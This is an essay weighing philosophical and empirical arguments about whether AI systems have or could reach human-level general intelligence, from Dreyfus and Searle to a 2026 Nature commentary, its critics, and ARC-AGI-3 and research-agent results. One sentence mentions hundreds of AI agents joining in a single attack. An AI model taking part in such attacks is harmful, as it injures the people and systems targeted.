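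Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they never start from a neutral list of facts. Their bodies, needs and skills make some things stand out, as a stream stands out to a thirsty hiker. He concluded that a machine without a body or needs might manage in a closed domain but could not cope with open situations, where nobody has settled in advance what is relevant.

Dreyfus was too pessimistic about chess, which he thought also required a human sense of what matters on the board. But researchers who tried to write out common sense as rules ran into much the same trouble he had described. Neural networks learn from examples instead of written rules, so in the 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he now located the difficulty in generalisation. Any set of examples can be generalised in many ways, and he argued that a network would do it as people do only if it shared their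 needs and had a body like theirs.

Dreyfus did not foresee how much people's writing would reveal about what they find relevant. Someone who writes about horse racing mentions the jockey far more often than the colour of the grandstand, and brings up an allergy when it explains why the favourite lost. A network trained on enough of this text might learn what matters to people without having their needs. How far that works is an empirical question, so Dreyfus's argument is much easier to test than Searle's.

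### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith predict failure on mathematical grounds. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* argues that nobody can engineer artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their premises, which come to roughly this:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and its cognitive workings in software.
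2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. The brain is a complex system. Its behaviour depends on more than the last step or two, and averaging over time and space loses information about it.
4. Nobody can build a predictive model of a complex system.
5. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

Rapaport objects that the fourth premise goes beyond what Landgrebe and Smith show, which is at most that no known kind of mathematics would work. The objection is correct, but the weaker conclusion still matters, because engineers have little reason to try if no mathematics that anyone can now imagine would work.

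His stronger objection is to the first premise. He distinguishes emulating a system, which means following the same procedure in detail, from simulating it, which means producing the same outputs from the same inputs by any procedure. AGI requires only simulation, and only to a human standard. People are imperfect drivers, for example, so a self-driving car matches them if it has serious accidents no more often than they do.

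The history of language models supports Rapaport here. Developers trained them to predict text, without modelling anyone's brain, and got systems that converse. Landgrebe and Smith, who called mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI, had argued that no adequate training material could exist because conversations follow no fixed distribution to sample from. They can reply that fooling judges 73% of the time, as GPT-4.5 did, is far from mastering a language. That may be so, but their argument would then rest on the present shortcomings of models, which can shrink, and no longer on a mathematical impossibility.

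### Definitions that count only performance

Some definitions of general intelligence mention nothing except what a system achieves. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the most exact one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They scored an agent π by

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so simple environments carry more weight. Nobody can calculate the score in practice, because no general method exists for finding K. But the formula is clear about what it leaves out. It has no term for how the agent chooses its actions, and over any fixed period a large enough lookup table could score as well as an agent that reasons.

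Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more usable scheme in *Levels of AGI* (2023), which rates systems by their breadth and by how well they perform compared with people. An "Emerging" system equals an unskilled person or does somewhat better, a "Competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, and "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Morris and her colleagues deliberately set no conditions on how a system works internally, so one could reach the top level without understanding anything.

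Other definitions require particular processes. In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) distinguish human-level intelligence, thinking as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, thinking the way people do. They define "True Intelligence" as human-like. It requires senses combined through a body, built-in directives, knowledge structures the system can revise, closely connected specialist parts and a layer that coordinates them. They add a sixth component, interconnectedness, which they cannot measure independently.

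Subasioglu and Subasioglu admit that their definition is a stipulation. It deliberately does not require a system to have experiences, and they leave open whether meeting all their conditions would be enough. Searle could accept all of these conditions and still say that a machine that meets them understands nothing.

Their best argument against performance definitions is that a test score mixes capacity with exposure. An adult who has never studied French can fail a French exam without being unintelligent, and a model may pass one because the questions were in its training data. If those data are secret, nobody can separate capacity from exposure afterwards. This is a serious problem for measurement, but not much of a reason to define intelligence by its inner workings, because a tester can also set problems that are new to everybody. Their other argument, that performance definitions give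 engineers no guidance on what to build, is weaker still, because a definition can be sound without such guidance, just as a definition of health can be sound without explaining how to cure disease.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the debate would go better with a separate word for each facet of intelligence. Geoffrey Hinton says language models are intelligent and Yann LeCun says they are less smart than a house cat, but Hinton is judging what they do, while LeCun is judging how well they reason and plan. New words would settle part of the dispute over the definitional claim but not the prediction of failure, because whether a system can do a task doesn't depend on what anyone calls it.

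### The Nature commentary

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes in their Nature commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They used a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. According to Johnson's article for UC San Diego, they required both breadth across fields and depth within them. They did not require perfection, mastery of every field or a mind that works like ours, since no individual person is perfect or masters everything.

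Their reasoning is an inference to the best explanation, as one of their critics, Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, describes it:

1. Current models solve new mathematical problems, pass professional exams in different fields, write working code and carry skills from one field to another.
2. When people do these things, we infer that they are intelligent, because that best explains what they do.
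3. We should apply the same standard to machines.
4. So the models are intelligent too.

Chen and colleagues' argument is close to Moor's of 1976, but with a longer list of achievements, which they sorted into three tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They held that frontier models had reached the expert tier, and that it would be unfair to demand the superhuman tier because hardly any human reaches it. They considered no single test decisive, but held that the evidence is cumulative.

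Evidence from exams does add up, though more slowly than the number of exams suggests. If a model passed ten exams by recalling memorised answers to each, we would learn little from the tenth pass that we had not learned from the first. Subasioglu and Subasioglu make a related complaint in a revised version of their paper, that a cascade of tests is only as good as the tests in it. Evidence accumulates quickly only when each test rules out an explanation that the others did not.

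### Understanding, bodies and agency

Chen and colleagues considered the objection that models don't genuinely understand the world because they lack a representation of it. They replied that a system has a world model if it can work out how things would turn out under different conditions. For example, a model would meet this criterion if it could say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, and what would happen if it landed on a pillow. Ali Hasan, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, pointed out that this reply conflicts with the Chinese room and that the commentary doesn't address the conflict. With a good enough rulebook, the man in Searle's thought experiment could answer the same questions in Chinese without understanding the language.

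Experiments on the inside of models would have given them a better answer. When researchers edited the board position encoded inside a network trained on Othello, its predictions changed to fit the altered board. This evidence of a working representation doesn't depend on defining a representation as the ability to give the right answers, though it still wouldn't satisfy Searle.

Chen and colleagues replied to the objection about bodies that people would credit intelligence to an alien who communicated only by radio, or to a brain in a vat. They added that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. These examples show that we can recognise intelligence without seeing a body do anything, but they don't address Dreyfus's claim, which was about how a thinker comes to know what matters. The alien presumably has a body too, and Hawking had a body with needs all his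 life and spent his first two decades moving about in it.

Daniel Story, also at Daily Nous, thought the definition shifted during the argument. Chen and colleagues first measured general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, then said that including tasks that involve movement was anthropocentric bias. They could avoid the inconsistency by saying that motor control isn't cognitive, as Morris and colleagues more or less did, but someone else could reasonably decide that it is.

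On agency, they granted that models don't form goals independently and usually act only when a user sets them a task. They compared a model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately when consulted and otherwise does nothing. Will Conner found this argument much too quick. He considers it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapting to pursue them. The oracle example shows only that something could be intelligent in some sense without doing so.

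Conner and Story dispute the definition. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* also disputes it, treating bodily experience and cooperation as the foundation of human intelligence. It also makes the factual claim that AI systems work in isolation and don't cooperate, which is hard to maintain now that hundreds of agents have joined in a single attack.

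### Disputes about the evidence

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied to the commentary in Nature and at greater length online. In a summary reproduced in the blog post *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), Capraro accuses people who say AGI has arrived of changing what the term means, mistaking high benchmark scores for an ability to handle novelty, and ignoring that very different processes can produce the same output.

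In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus appeal to Legg and Hutter for the original standard of robust, flexible competence across many environments. That standard measures only what an agent achieves, so models that did well enough in enough unfamiliar environments would meet it whether or not they understood anything. The charge about the definition is therefore weaker than it looks, and the real disagreement with Chen and colleagues is over how well models perform.

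Quattrociocchi and colleagues rightly point out that developers have strong financial reasons to train models on material that resembles the tests. They also note that medical models have given correct answers with key inputs missing, but that their answers became unstable after small changes to the questions. They are less fair when they use Eugene Goostman, a 2014 chatbot that posed as a boy, to rebut the claim about the Turing test, because conversation was only the lowest of the commentary's three tiers.

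They also cite economic evidence, including Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI automation would raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of firms reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. Such figures are poor evidence about what a model can do, because a firm may be slow to reorganise its work around a capable system, as it may be with a capable new employee.

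Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* disputes the inference from passing the bar exam to knowing the law. It argues that passing shows only that a model behaves as if it knows the law. It adds that current systems don't even behave as if they know the law in ways that matter in practice, such as valuing truth. If the second point is right, the first is unnecessary, because a system that invents cases already fails to behave as if it knows the law.

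### Disputes about the inference

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus illustrate their objection to the inference with pigeons. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from those without, and could do so with new photographs. Nobody concludes that the pigeons could reason about people. The example is apt, but the paper's conclusion from such cases, that similar behaviour "provides no insight" into the underlying process, is too strong. The pigeons' success with new photographs showed that they had not merely memorised the old ones.

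In a study of news sources, language models and people often gave the same verdict on whether a source was reliable, but used different criteria. When the evidence was mixed or thin, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, whereas the models gave confident verdicts. This difference in how they judge shows in their behaviour, so a tester could find it by asking about confidence as well as the verdict, without examining the models' internal workings.

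Two of the same critics had already argued in December 2025 that such differences affect every stage of a model's judgement. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) divide human judgement into seven stages and find that models differ from people at each: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causal reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and value. For example, a person hears a tense voice, but a model gets only the transcript and might take "say that again and see what happens" for a neutral remark. They acknowledge that models have become better at detecting tone.

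Some argue that picking one token after another by probability amounts to a random walk on a graph of words, and that nothing in this procedure refers to truth. They conclude that models have no beliefs and no representation of the world.

The description of the walk is accurate, but the conclusion doesn't follow. One could also describe the neighbour's side of a conversation by giving the probability of each word she might type next, and that wouldn't show that she has no beliefs about beans. Whether there are beliefs depends on what produces the probabilities, which the description leaves out. In the Othello network, a representation of the board helped to produce them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a stronger case when they list specific differences between models and people, because each can be checked.

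In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) disputes only the inference from behaviour to intelligence. He argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do. On his view, we already have another explanation for what language models do, the statistical optimisation of next-token prediction, so we don't need intelligence to explain it. To establish AGI, he writes, someone would have to show that the known mechanism can't fully account for the system's behaviour.

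No machine could meet that demand, since everything a machine does comes from its mechanism. If neuroscientists fully explained the brain, people would fail to meet it too. Vannacci might reply that people don't have to meet it, because the concept of intelligence comes from them. But next-token prediction also explains less than he thinks. Developers trained the model to predict tokens in roughly the sense that natural selection "trained" animals to leave offspring, and neither fact explains how a particular problem got solved. In Johnson's account, Leon Bergen concedes that researchers can't explain in detail how the models' abilities emerged.

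In Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better objection to the same step. He argues that an inference to the best explanation should use all the available evidence, including how a thing came about. A glance is enough to tell that an apple in a shop was grown, but it would not be enough if we knew that many people had been making imitation fruit and some of it might be on the shelf. We know that engineers built language models to produce human-like text, so treating the models' answers more cautiously than a person's is not bias.

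That seems right, and it defeats the simple form of the commentary's third premise. But all the evidence has to include what researchers have found inside the models, and some of those findings count in the models' favour. Maudlin also cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being larger than the visible universe, as Block's lookup table would be. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

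Another commenter, Patrick Lin, thought that the whole argument depended on behaviourism. A related charge is verificationism, the doctrine that a statement means no more than the observations that would confirm it, so that "it understands" can only mean "it passes the tests". This charge is fair to Chen and colleagues' reply about world models, where they define an inner capacity by its outputs, but not to their main argument, where they infer an unseen explanation from behaviour and so assume that there is something more than the behaviour.

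*Turing cycles* (2026), another blog post, objects more to the question than to any step in the argument. If human-level intelligence covers many loosely related abilities, a system can be far above the human level in some and below it in others, so neither yes nor no is a good answer.

### How the prediction of failure has fared

The prediction that systems without understanding will fail somewhere is hard to test in its general form, because every system and every person fails at something. If a model stopped failing, that could mean either that the prediction was false or that the model had come to understand. Dreyfus's version is easier to test because it is about bodies and needs, and we can tell that a language model has no body without first deciding whether it understands.

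ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games, comes close to what he had in mind. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has a few possible actions, but gets no instructions. It has to work out the rules, which features matter and what counts as winning by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve every game, while the best model at the time of release scored 0.50%.

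Models have since improved on that score, which critics could have taken as proof of a missing capacity. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Astra's test used the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows a model each screen and passes on its moves, which is the same for every model. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models' scores, and said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

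The same model got both scores, so the gap between them came from the software around it. Part of what looked like a failure to understand the games may therefore have been trouble keeping track of them. OpenAI's features may also suit this kind of game particularly well.

Either score counts against the view that only a creature with a body and needs can find out what matters in an unfamiliar setting. But the games are small and closed. Somebody designed each one, and only a few things in it can matter, so there are no unforeseen factors like a horse's allergy to goldenrod. Dreyfus could fairly say that his claim was about situations without such limits.

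Research is more like that, because nobody can tell a researcher in advance which facts will matter. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus played down reports that models had solved isolated open problems in mathematics, citing Terence Tao's view that these results mostly recombined existing techniques. The results are no longer isolated: in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from a single unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can check, though OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Tao's point may still apply to many of the manuscripts, as it does to much good human mathematics.

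Agents have done worse on questions that are less well defined than a theorem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours at OpenAI had still needed a person to intervene. This agrees with the complaint by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that models depend on people to set up, check and correct their work.

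Two rejected results are a very small sample, and new researchers also need a supervisor to step in. To connect such failures with a lack of understanding, a critic has to show that people who understand the subject rarely fail in this way. The Potemkin study, in which models defined concepts correctly and then misapplied them, tried to do this with models that are now old. A test of research agents would compare them with capable newcomers given the same questions, time and help. If the newcomers chose sensible experiments and the agents ran pointless ones flawlessly, that would look a lot like what Dreyfus predicted.
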